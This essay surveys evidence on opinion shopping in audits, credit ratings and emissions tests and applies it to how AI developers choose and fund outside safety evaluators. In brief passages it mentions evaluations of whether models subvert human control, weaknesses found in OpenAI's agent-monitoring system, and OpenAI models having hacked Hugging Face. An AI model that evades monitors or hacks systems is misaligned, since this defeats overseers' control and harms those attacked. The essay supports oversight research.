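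This definition may also partly explain the other gaps. If the odds followed the pattern in Lennox's American data, companies that kept their auditor after a clean opinion would mostly count as shoppers, and those that kept their auditor after a going-concern opinion would mostly count as non-shoppers. Auditors tend to repeat last year's opinion, so the shoppers would receive fewer warnings even if no company was trying to avoid one.

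Among companies that shopped for an opinion, only those that changed auditors were more likely than non-shoppers to have to correct their accounts later. Choi and his co-authors offer an explanation similar to DeAngelo's, that a new auditor still has its start-up costs to recover.

The audit firms that attracted the most companies switching auditors in search of a favourable opinion tended to be outside the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms, and they also did poorer work for their other clients. Opinion shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, soon after the new oversight board began work, and then returned to its earlier level.

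Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, also applied Lennox's method to distressed American companies from 2004 to 2015. They found that companies that had received a going-concern opinion successfully shopped for a clean one the following period. Shopping was more common among companies that moved to auditors outside the Big 4.

### Internal controls and competition between auditors

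Since 2004, auditors of many American companies have also had to give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. If a company still has a "material weakness" at the end of the year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion. A less serious flaw, called a "significant deficiency", does not require one. The classification depends on how likely the flaw is to let a serious error through, so two honest auditors could easily classify the same flaw differently.

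Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied Lennox's method to internal control opinions. They studied 11,361 company-years between 2005 and 2011, all beginning with a Big 4 auditor. Companies changed auditors in only 322 of them, moving to another Big 4 firm in 197 cases, a mid-sized firm in 90 and a smaller one in 35. Overall, companies tended to make the choice that gave them better odds of a clean opinion. The evidence was weaker for companies that stayed within the Big 4, where only one of two measures of the difference in odds gave a significant result.

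Shopping was also more common where auditors competed harder. For each metropolitan area, Newton and colleagues measured how close the auditor's nearest rival was in market share, and how evenly audit fees were spread among firms. They compared markets above and below the median for competition. They found shopping only in the more competitive markets when they measured the difference in odds as a difference in probabilities, but in both groups when they used the raw scores.

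A company in a competitive audit market has more auditors to choose from, and its current auditor has more reason to fear being replaced. Competition had a similar effect in Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies.

Here too, late auditor changes looked more suspicious than early ones. Companies dismissed 237 auditors in the first half of the financial year and 85 in the second half. With the probability measure, all nine versions of the test found opinion shopping among the late dismissals, and none found it among the early ones.

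Some of the resulting clean opinions were probably wrong. The sample included 1,124 company-years in which the auditor reported no material weakness but the accounts later turned out to contain a misstatement. Newton and colleagues also found evidence of shopping in this group.

However, Ettredge and colleagues (2011) found that companies that received an adverse opinion on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors and to choose better ones, presumably to show that they were fixing the problem. Newton and colleagues broadly accept this. The two papers' findings are compatible if most companies that change auditors after an adverse opinion want a better one and a minority want a more lenient one.

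The studies conflict more sharply over going-concern opinions. Newton and colleagues found shopping for these opinions before the 2002 Act but none afterwards, whereas Choi and colleagues and Desai and colleagues both found it after the Act. Newton and colleagues suggest that companies now care more about the opinion on their controls.

The difference in samples seems a more likely explanation. Newton and colleagues studied fairly healthy clients of the Big 4, and fewer than 1 per cent of them received a going-concern opinion in a given year. A test with so few of these warnings could easily miss opinion shopping. The distressed companies in the other studies had much more reason to fear a warning, and more of them used smaller auditors.

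### Shopping for friendlier figures

A company may want an auditor who will accept favourable figures in its accounts, even if it was never likely to receive a modified opinion. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) looked for this in accounting estimates, which are figures that managers have to judge for themselves. Suppose a company buys a machine for $10 million and expects it to last five years, so it charges $2 million a year against its profits. If it expected the machine to last ten years, the annual charge would fall to $1 million and its annual profit would rise by the same amount. A company that changes such an estimate has to disclose the effect on its profits, so researchers can see the exact amount.

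DeFond and colleagues followed 1,528 companies that switched auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015. In the three years before a switch, companies made a discretionary, profit-raising change to an accounting estimate in 2.0 per cent of company-years. Both the likelihood and the average size of these changes more than doubled in the three years afterwards, with the likelihood rising by about 2.5 percentage points.

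Changes that lowered profits did not become more common, and neither did changes forced on the company by an outside event such as a court settlement or tax audit. This helps to rule out the innocent explanation that a new finance director reviewed the old estimates and hired a new auditor at the same time, because we would then expect more changes in both directions.

Other evidence supports this. Companies that raised their profits this way after changing auditors were more likely to have to correct those profits downwards later, and their shares did worse. They had often changed auditors in the last quarter of the year or after a disagreement with the old one. Companies also tended to move to auditors whose other clients made more of these accounting changes.

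This is some of the strongest evidence of harmful shopping, because it does not rest mainly on predicting an opinion that was never issued. Even after a change of auditor, though, more than 95 per cent of company-years had no profit-raising change of this kind. DeFond and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a new auditor knowingly accepted a doubtful estimate or knew too little about the client to object.

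### Changing the partner or the office

A company can sometimes get a different opinion without changing audit firms. Enron's managers, for example, pressed Arthur Andersen to remove Carl Bass, one of its technical experts, from their account after he questioned some of Enron's accounting.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, looked for the same behaviour in China, where the partner in charge has to sign the audit report. They applied Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012, comparing each company's odds of a modified opinion with and without a change of partner. They found that companies successfully shopped for partners, and were more likely to succeed if they were economically important to the audit firm and less likely if the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The successful shoppers also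 had lower earnings quality, meaning their reported profits were a less reliable guide to how the business was doing.

The study also compared the partners' own records. Where a company's opinion improved after a change, the incoming partner had a much stronger tendency to issue clean opinions than the outgoing one. This comparison is useful because it provides evidence about the partners themselves, whereas most of the other studies infer an auditor's leniency from what happens to its clients.

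Such shopping was likely in China because investors had weak legal protection, auditors faced little risk of lawsuits, and standards varied a lot between partners in the same firm. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used the same method in Spain and found that companies successfully shopped between audit firms but not between partners.

*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) points in the opposite direction. It studied American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm, and its 2019 revision covers 2000 to 2017. It found that companies avoided going-concern opinions by changing offices, so the shopping worked by Lennox's test. But shopping was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and successful shoppers had higher earnings quality afterwards than unsuccessful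 ones. An earlier version, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found that the effect was stronger when larger offices and industry specialists were involved.

Chen, Francis and Hou conclude that these companies mainly wanted a more accurate opinion. That fits Dye's model, in which a change of auditor often reflects good news about the company. A sound company with an inexperienced local auditor might well do better with a specialist, and investors would benefit too.

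The successful shoppers tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms, meaning going-concern opinions for companies that did not need them. This evidence is less convincing than the rest because, although a low rate of false alarms can be a sign of skill, an office that never warned anybody would also have none. The honest explanation is credible because of the shoppers' low bankruptcy risk and better accounts afterwards.

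Other research suggests that many companies prefer a good auditor. Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed each other's work. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. If most companies had wanted a careless auditor, the opposite should have happened.

A new auditor can also miss a problem without being lenient. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, studied why British auditors so often failed to warn of a coming bankruptcy. He found that managers changed auditors to avoid qualified reports, but that a change also made reports less accurate because the new auditor knew less about the company. He concluded that managers' switching was not necessarily against investors' interests.

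Both motives are probably real, and the type of move gives some indication of which one applies. Distressed companies that moved to smaller auditors with weaker reputations tended to have worse accounts afterwards, while sounder companies that moved to another office of the same firm had better ones. The second result may not apply to changes of audit firm, because offices of the same firm share its name, which gives the firm reason to stop any one of them from damaging its reputation. Neither result shows what a particular company intended.

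### The opinion nobody wrote

Every study that uses Lennox's method must estimate an opinion that no auditor gave. Harlow's 35 per cent chance of a modified opinion from a new auditor is estimated from companies that did change auditors. The estimate is correct for Harlow only if those companies were like Harlow in every respect that matters to an auditor, apart from differences the model accounts for.

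The new auditors may not have been more lenient than the old ones. Suppose all auditors are equally strict, and give modified opinions to 70 per cent of companies that are still declining and 10 per cent of those that have started to recover. Suppose also that managers know about a recovery before it shows up in the accounts, perhaps because they have arranged a new loan. If 13 per cent of the companies that stay with their auditor are recovering, about 62 per cent of all those that stay will receive modified opinions. If 58 per cent of the companies that switch are recovering, about 35 per cent of all those that switch will receive them. These are the same odds that Harlow faced, even though every auditor in this example is equally strict.

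A difference as large as 58 to 13 per cent is unlikely after controlling for profits, debts and defaults. But a smaller difference could still explain part of the gap, and a bigger sample would not remove that difference.

Harsh final opinions could create the same illusion. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) found in *An Examination of Bargaining Power during the Terminal Year* that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions in their final year with a client. They attribute this to auditors having more bargaining power when the client is replacing them. If some of those warnings were unjustified, the new auditor would be right to drop them but would look lenient in Lennox's model.

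Managers might also dismiss an auditor out of anger. In Lennox's American data, a new auditor improved the odds of a favourable opinion mainly for companies that had received a modified opinion the year before. A manager who dismissed the auditor only to punish it for that opinion would look the same in the data as one shopping for a better opinion. The motive hardly matters to the auditor, which loses a client after reporting bad news in either case.

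All these problems could make shopping look more common than it is, but the method can also miss real cases. An auditor that expects to lose a client over a modified opinion may give a clean one, and then the company has no need to leave. Lennox's method detects only differences between old and new auditors. If every auditor in a market became equally lenient for fear of losing clients, P0 and P1 would be the same for every company, and the method would detect no shopping.

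## Whether shopping grows when more depends on the verdict

Companies shop for audit opinions, but that does not show that they shop more when an adverse opinion has heavier consequences. A company might try just as hard to avoid an embarrassing opinion as a ruinous one. A direct test would increase the consequences of an adverse verdict while keeping the examiners, their fees and their clients the same. Real changes rarely isolate the consequences this way. A law that attaches a penalty to a verdict often also limits who may give the verdict, and companies that expect bad news try to avoid contracts that would penalize them for it.

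Credit ratings come closest to such a test, because the same downgrade can cost one borrower nothing and another a lot of money.

### When a downgrade raises the interest bill

Some loan contracts tie the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, give the example of a $2.25 billion credit line that Walt Disney arranged in 2005. Disney paid 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate if its rating was A+ or A, and 0.14 points if it was A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while one from A to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. A rating agency that downgrades a borrower may therefore raise the interest bill of the client that pays its fees.

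Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 such loans to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016, using ratings from the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6 per cent chance of a downgrade. Where the next downgrade would cost one standard deviation more, or about 0.12 percentage points of interest, the chance was 0.67 points lower, a drop of about a quarter. On a fully drawn loan of average size, that extra interest comes to about $1.1 million a year. The agencies also took about 155 days longer to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost more.

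Several checks suggest that the agencies were favouring their clients. The effect was larger when an agency's own rating set the interest rate and when the client was likely to bring in more fees. It did not appear in loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade did not change the interest owed. It persisted when commodity prices crashed and the affected borrowers had little chance of hiding their troubles.

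The main alternative explanation is selection. Managers who privately expect good news might accept steep penalties for a downgrade, and then receive few downgrades because they were right. To address this, Herpfer and Maturana compared each loan with itself at different times, and the effect roughly doubled to 1.43 points. Within a single loan, though, the cost of the next downgrade changes only when the borrower's rating changes. Part of the larger effect may therefore come from companies that an agency had just downgraded to a rating where the next downgrade would cost more, and would not have downgraded again soon anyway. But the borrowers with more to lose did not later outperform the others, which makes it less likely that their managers had known about good news in advance.

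This is the best evidence that an examiner's leniency grows with the stakes, because the agency, the method of payment and often the loan are the same on both sides of the comparison. It is not evidence of shopping, since nobody changed agencies. In the worked example, the equivalent is a strict tester that becomes more lenient as a failure has worse consequences for its client. In *Do rating agencies cater?*, Kraft (2015) found something similar in the adjustments that Moody's makes to a company's reported figures. These were more favourable for borrowers whose loans depended on their ratings, although the difference was smaller in two circumstances involving the agency's reputation.

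Punishing the rating agencies did not noticeably help. Moody's and S&P both reached large settlements with the US Justice Department over how they had rated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and both renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. But Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood weakened afterwards.

Some readers of the ratings were not misled by them. Where a downgrade would cost one standard deviation more, banks charged a spread over the benchmark rate that was about 6 per cent higher. A year after a loan began, buyers in the resale market demanded a much smaller premium for this risk. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans than other loans, and sold them sooner.

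### A third opinion at the investment-grade line

A bond rated BBB− or better is investment grade, and one rated lower is high-yield or "junk". The line matters because many regulations and investment funds use it. An American life insurer, for example, has had to hold more than three times as much capital against a BB bond as against a BBB one.

During the 2000s, a bond with two ratings was usually classified by the lower one, and a bond with three by the middle one. Suppose Moody's rates a bond just below the cutoff for investment grade and S&P rates it just above. The bond is junk, but the issuer can pay Fitch, the third large agency, for another rating. If Fitch rates it above the cutoff, the bond becomes investment grade. Otherwise it stays junk, and the issuer has lost only the fee.

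*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) used this rule to study why companies buy a third rating. The sample covered corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P had rated, mostly between 2000 and 2008. If the two agencies' ratings fell on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, a bond without a Fitch rating was about twice as likely to get one. The chance of breaking a tie had no such effect elsewhere on the rating scale.

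When Moody's and S&P disagreed, adding a Fitch rating improved a bond's official classification about 65 per cent of the time, and about 85 per cent of the time when only one of them rated the bond investment grade. In those investment-grade disputes, a bond that Fitch lifted into investment grade had a yield about 0.41 percentage points lower, relative to government bonds, than one that Fitch left as junk. Away from the investment-grade line, a new Fitch rating had no detectable effect on yields. Fitch's ratings predicted defaults less accurately than those of Moody's and S&P, and added no significant information to them.

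Bongaerts and colleagues are reluctant to call this shopping. If Skreta and Veldkamp are right, issuers should shop most when a bond's quality is uncertain. The data did not show this, and companies with more volatile share prices were less likely to add a Fitch rating. Cantor and Packer had earlier studied ratings from 1994 and also found that third ratings were more optimistic, but they found no evidence that issuers sought them for shopping or regulatory reasons. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that issuers were mainly buying regulatory status, though they found some suggestive evidence of shopping at the investment-grade line.

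That distinction matters less for the effect of stakes, because an issuer that pays for another opinion mainly when it could change the bond's legal treatment is responding to the consequence either way. The comparison also holds much else constant, since the same three agencies, all paid by issuers, rated bonds across the whole scale.

The paper acknowledges that selection remains a significant concern. Companies near the line may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Bonds with a Fitch rating were also more likely to have their other ratings change later, so some issuers may have bought the third rating as insurance against a future downgrade.

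How the rule combined the verdicts mattered as much as the consequence. If the lowest of all the ratings had counted, a third rating could only have hurt the issuer. American banking regulators proposed using the lowest rating in July 2008 to discourage what they called "ratings arbitrage".

The tie-breaking rating may also have done some good. Junk bonds traded much less often than investment-grade ones, but bonds that Fitch's rating moved into investment grade largely avoided this problem. Investors who lacked the means to research a company may have been willing to trade its bonds once a third agency had rated them investment grade.

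### When ratings acquire legal force

Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, modelled an agency that decides whether to investigate the bonds it rates, when a high rating also gives the buyer a regulatory benefit such as a lower capital requirement. If that benefit is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and sells high ratings. In a later version, Opp and colleagues show that such a benefit can make ratings more or less informative but always increases the volume of highly rated securities.

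An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an agency can charge whatever its ratings are worth to buyers. The buyers know how the agency operates and are never fooled. Of 100 bonds, 60 are good and worth 10 units more than they cost each, while 40 are bad and worth 10 units less. Investigating all 100 costs the agency 100 units in total. A high rating on any bond, good or bad, gives its buyer a regulatory benefit of b.

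If the agency investigates, it gives high ratings only to the good bonds and earns 60 × (10 + b) − 100. If it skips the investigation and rates every bond highly, it earns 60 × (10 + b) − 40 × (10 − b). Investigating is more profitable when 40 × (10 − b) is greater than 100, which means b is below 7.5. Above 7.5, buyers value the regulatory benefit so much that the agency earns more by rating every bond highly.

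Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 bonds are good and that investigating costs 250 units. Without a regulatory benefit, the agency would spend 250 units to earn 200, so it doesn't rate the bonds. A moderate benefit of 4 units per bond raises its earnings to 280, so it investigates and produces information that nobody would otherwise have produced. Similarly, a binding rule could lead AI developers to pay for thorough tests that they would not otherwise have commissioned.

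Credit ratings gained much more legal force in 1975, when the SEC began to use them in setting how much capital brokers must hold and accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, compared Moody's ratings in force at the end of May 1975 with those it issued between July 1975 and the end of 1978. Among companies with the same rating, those rated after the change were more likely to default by 1987. The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, reports that companies first rated Baa, the lowest investment-grade category, were 19 per cent more likely to fall to junk if their rating came after the rule. Behr and colleagues found no similar result when they moved the dividing line to other years.

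Moody's had already switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, so that change does not explain the timing. Reduced competition might, because the rule gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch a protected market, and the SEC recognised no other agency until 1982. Behr and colleagues argue that an agency with guaranteed customers has less reason to be careful, which could lower the quality of its ratings even if no issuer shops around. Ratings gained legal force at the same time as rivals lost access, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

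A narrower change in 2002 is more useful. American regulators lowered the capital that banks had to hold against highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages, but not against comparable ones backed by home loans. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) describes a study by Stanton and Wallace, which found that agencies then upgraded the commercial securities much faster than the residential ones. Prices of the highly rated commercial securities also rose relative to similar corporate bonds, while prices of lower-rated ones did not react similarly. The change made more depend on the ratings of the commercial securities only, though issuers chose and paid the agencies for both kinds. But commercial property and housing are different markets, and some of the upgrades might have reflected real differences in how the loans performed.

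Two studies of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, reach different conclusions. According to Behr and colleagues, Bruno and co-authors found in 2013 that the quality of the agency's ratings did not decline after the SEC recognised it, even though recognition gave the ratings regulatory uses. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would let its customers earn more without holding extra capital. Fazeli takes this as support for the theory that rating-based rules encourage inflated ratings whoever pays. The 2013 finding is more relevant to the effect of stakes because it compares the same agency before and after its ratings gained legal force. It may also suggest that an examiner is harder to corrupt when the people who rely on its verdict pay for it.

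### Taking the consequence away

If legal force inflates ratings, removing it should make them more accurate. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Soroushian explains that regulators replaced the ratings with general definitions of creditworthiness, official formulas and assessments by other outside bodies.

This was a poor experiment, because the consequence faded slowly and never disappeared. The SEC's *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M* describes a June 2023 rule as the last of six, with the other five finished between 2011 and 2015. State insurance regulators kept using ratings for most bonds. The Act also changed the agencies' supervision and legal liability, so a researcher who found better ratings after 2010 could not easily identify the cause. Private contracts still referred to ratings too,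 and the leniency that Herpfer and Maturana measured in loans stayed largely stable through 2016.

The replacements for ratings also had problems. Under the general definitions, a bank judges the quality of its own bonds, subject to its supervisor's agreement, and Soroushian notes that banks have a strong incentive to overstate that quality. The previous international rules had sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk with different capital requirements. The new American version had only one level, so holding safer corporate bonds no longer lowered a bank's capital requirement. Ratings may well have been inflated, but they had given banks a reason to avoid some of the risk.

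### Audit opinions that breach a loan

A going-concern opinion can put a company in breach of its loan agreement, which typically lets the lender demand repayment or better terms. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, studied companies with private loans, some of which barred the borrower from receiving such an opinion. Borrowers under this restriction were more likely to receive one, and they paid higher audit fees. If the heavier consequence had mainly led them to find lenient auditors, they should have received fewer such opinions.

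This is evidence that higher stakes don't always soften the verdict, but it doesn't show that the clause made auditors stricter. Lenders tended to put the clause in longer loans and loans to weaker borrowers, who would have received more warnings anyway. *Debt Covenant Violations, Firm Financial Distress, and Auditor Actions* (Bhaskar, Krishnan and Yu, 2016) similarly links breaches of loan terms to higher audit fees and more going-concern opinions. The clause could also make a warning more accurate by weakening the company, since a borrower is less likely to survive if its lender can call in the loan.

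Loans with the clause were also more likely to restrict the borrower's choice of auditor, which is another reason these borrowers may not have shopped successfully. The lender stood to lose money if the auditor was too lenient, and it could refuse to lend unless the borrower accepted the restriction. Menon and Williams therefore studied a heavier consequence together with a partial remedy for shopping, and their comparison can't separate their effects.

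Borrowers can also bargain over which warnings count. Law360's *A Lender's Guide To Going Concern Qualifications* says that loan agreements commonly make exceptions for warnings caused by a debt that is due soon or by an expected breach of a financial condition. A borrower with such an exception has less need for a lenient auditor, because it can receive the warning and still keep the loan.

The consequences are stronger in China, where stock exchanges can suspend or delist a company after certain kinds of modified opinion. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Chinese companies successfully shopped for audit partners, as one would expect if a bad opinion could end a listing. But the finding does not show how much of the shopping such rules caused. Measuring that would require comparing companies before and after a rule took effect, or comparing opinions that trigger a suspension with similar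 ones that do not.

### Emissions tests and the station next door

Failing a vehicle emissions test has a consequence much closer to a ban on release. In New York, the owner chooses a private testing station and pays a fee set by the state. A car that fails needs repairs and a retest, which the owner can have done at any station. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

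Most stations also repair cars, so a loyal customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year. Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what else they took into account. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so even at the lower figure, one more competitor led stations to pass roughly one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the effect of the average one.

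The pattern strongly suggests cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Competition had a clear effect on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but almost none on newer ones. The older cars could pass with two electronic self-checks incomplete, but the newer ones with only one, so it was harder for a mechanic to pass a faulty newer car by erasing its stored error codes.

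However, the study compares different levels of competition, while every failing car faced the same requirements. It therefore shows that examiners are more lenient on a binding test when customers can easily go elsewhere, but not that making the test binding made them more lenient. Still, it is hard to see why a driver would want a fraudulent pass from a test with no consequences.

The consequence also did some good, because repairs after a failed test often fixed the underlying fault. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The other 50 to 80 per cent did fail, even though customers chose the examiner and some examiners cheated. The low figure, 50 per cent, is the same share that the lenient tester caught in the worked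 example.

### How much of the causal claim survives

Heavier consequences probably make favourable verdicts more common, at least when the examined company chooses and pays the examiner. The evidence from loan contracts and the 2002 capital rule supports this, and in both comparisons the stakes differed while the method of payment stayed the same. The evidence on third ratings at the investment-grade line supports a related claim, that companies buy an extra opinion when it could change how the law treats them.

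The narrower claim, that companies replace their examiners more often when a rule raises the stakes, has much less support because none of these studies measures it. Lennox and later researchers measured replacement but did not vary the consequences of the verdict, while the credit-rating studies varied the consequences but mostly looked at the agencies that companies already had. One could infer from the two together that replacement rises with the stakes, and it would be surprising if it never did. But if higher stakes make existing examiners more lenient, they might even reduce the number of visible replacements.

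The size of the effect is also uncertain. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade cut the chance of one by about a quarter, but that cost was only slightly higher interest payments. Nobody can safely extend the figure to a verdict that keeps a product off the market. One reason is that, in Opp and colleagues' model, an agency can keep investigating honestly as the stakes rise and then stop investigating altogether once they pass a certain point.

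The effect is not inevitable, either. Egan-Jones's ratings reportedly did not get worse when they gained legal force, and auditors gave more warnings to borrowers whose loans depended on a clean audit opinion than to other borrowers. In both cases, the people who stood to lose from a false pass had some power over the examiner, as its customers or through the loan agreement. The victims of a dangerous AI model would usually have no such power, so a law would have to provide it. A law that only stopped developers from changing testers would not be enough, because the rating agencies became more lenient towards existing clients.

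## How AI developers choose testers now, and how far the audit comparison holds

AI developers pick their own testers, much as companies pick their auditors, but the best-known nonprofit testers refuse cash. They still need access to unreleased models and internal records, which only the developer can provide, so a developer could reward or punish them by granting or withholding that access.

### Anthropic's testers

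In October 2026 Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had hacked. Anthropic had just started giving a METR team almost the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that its six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace.

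METR relies on donations and takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models for its tests and research. METR's *Updates* mention about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026.

Accenture, by contrast, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, as does Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, even though the company's own announcement said that pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

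Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

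Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year for a firm with annual revenue in the tens of billions. By DeAngelo's argument, a firm that large has too much other business at risk to bend a report for one client. But Faculty, a specialist AI business within Accenture, leads the evaluation, and the contract presumably matters far more to Faculty than to the group. An alarming report about Claude could also hurt Accenture's sales of Claude projects. The OpenAI partnership reduces that risk somewhat, since customers put off Claude might hire Accenture to install ChatGPT instead.

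### OpenAI's testers

OpenAI announced four testers in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to subvert human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo had already done research with OpenAI on related questions. METR will carry out two assessments, one of misbehaviour in a large training run and one of OpenAI's monitoring.

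The third tester, Transluce, published its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The nonprofit said it would take no payment for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

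The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, another developer, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

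OpenAI can stop using any tester on a short pilot without dismissing it, by not inviting it back. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much to show it next time. In DeAngelo's account, auditors are vulnerable because they want next year's fees, and a nonprofit tester may want next year's access just as much.

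### Government testers

Governments also test models, through bodies such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund these bodies, so they do not need a developer's fees. But Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that American government testers all sit in the executive branch, which has other dealings with the developers. It buys their models, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers, each worth up to $200 million.

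The essay is mainly about the narrow danger that no executive agency would look hard for a model secretly loyal to the executive. But the same dealings could affect ordinary safety tests. An agency that already relied on a model would have some reason not to fail it, and an administration in a dispute with a developer might want the developer's model to fail.

### Whether developers have dropped critical testers

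There seems to be no documented case of a developer dropping a tester because of its findings. In the clearest examples, developers kept working with testers that had criticized them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

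METR was critical again in November, when its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR published that work in October, and by mid-November OpenAI had preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring.

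These cases show that developers can tolerate criticism that does them little harm. In both reviews of Anthropic's research risks, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and no finding obliged either company to delay anything. Such findings probably harm a developer far less than was needed to make shopping for a lenient tester worthwhile in the worked example.

A developer can also avoid a tester by never inviting it, which leaves no trace. It has less reason to replace a tester whose reports it can suppress. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it let the review appear without redactions.

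### Doubts about the testers' independence

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, at least one observer who welcomed the review was already warning that the process had not been tried when the risk was large. The pressure would be greater then, and the observer saw the choice of a biased reviewer as a particularly serious threat. The worked example reflects the same worry, and evidence from loan contracts gives that worry some support.

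The harshest critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic could remove it at any time.

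Gyges also makes two financial objections. The free model use that METR accepts could be worth millions of dollars. Some of METR's recent funding also came through a RAND Corporation programme that had been funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but concedes there is no proof.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve testing and research organisations. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support the testers, and staff move between the companies, charities and testers. By METR's own definition, a conflict of interest exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test and suggests that most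 people would trust the assessments less if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

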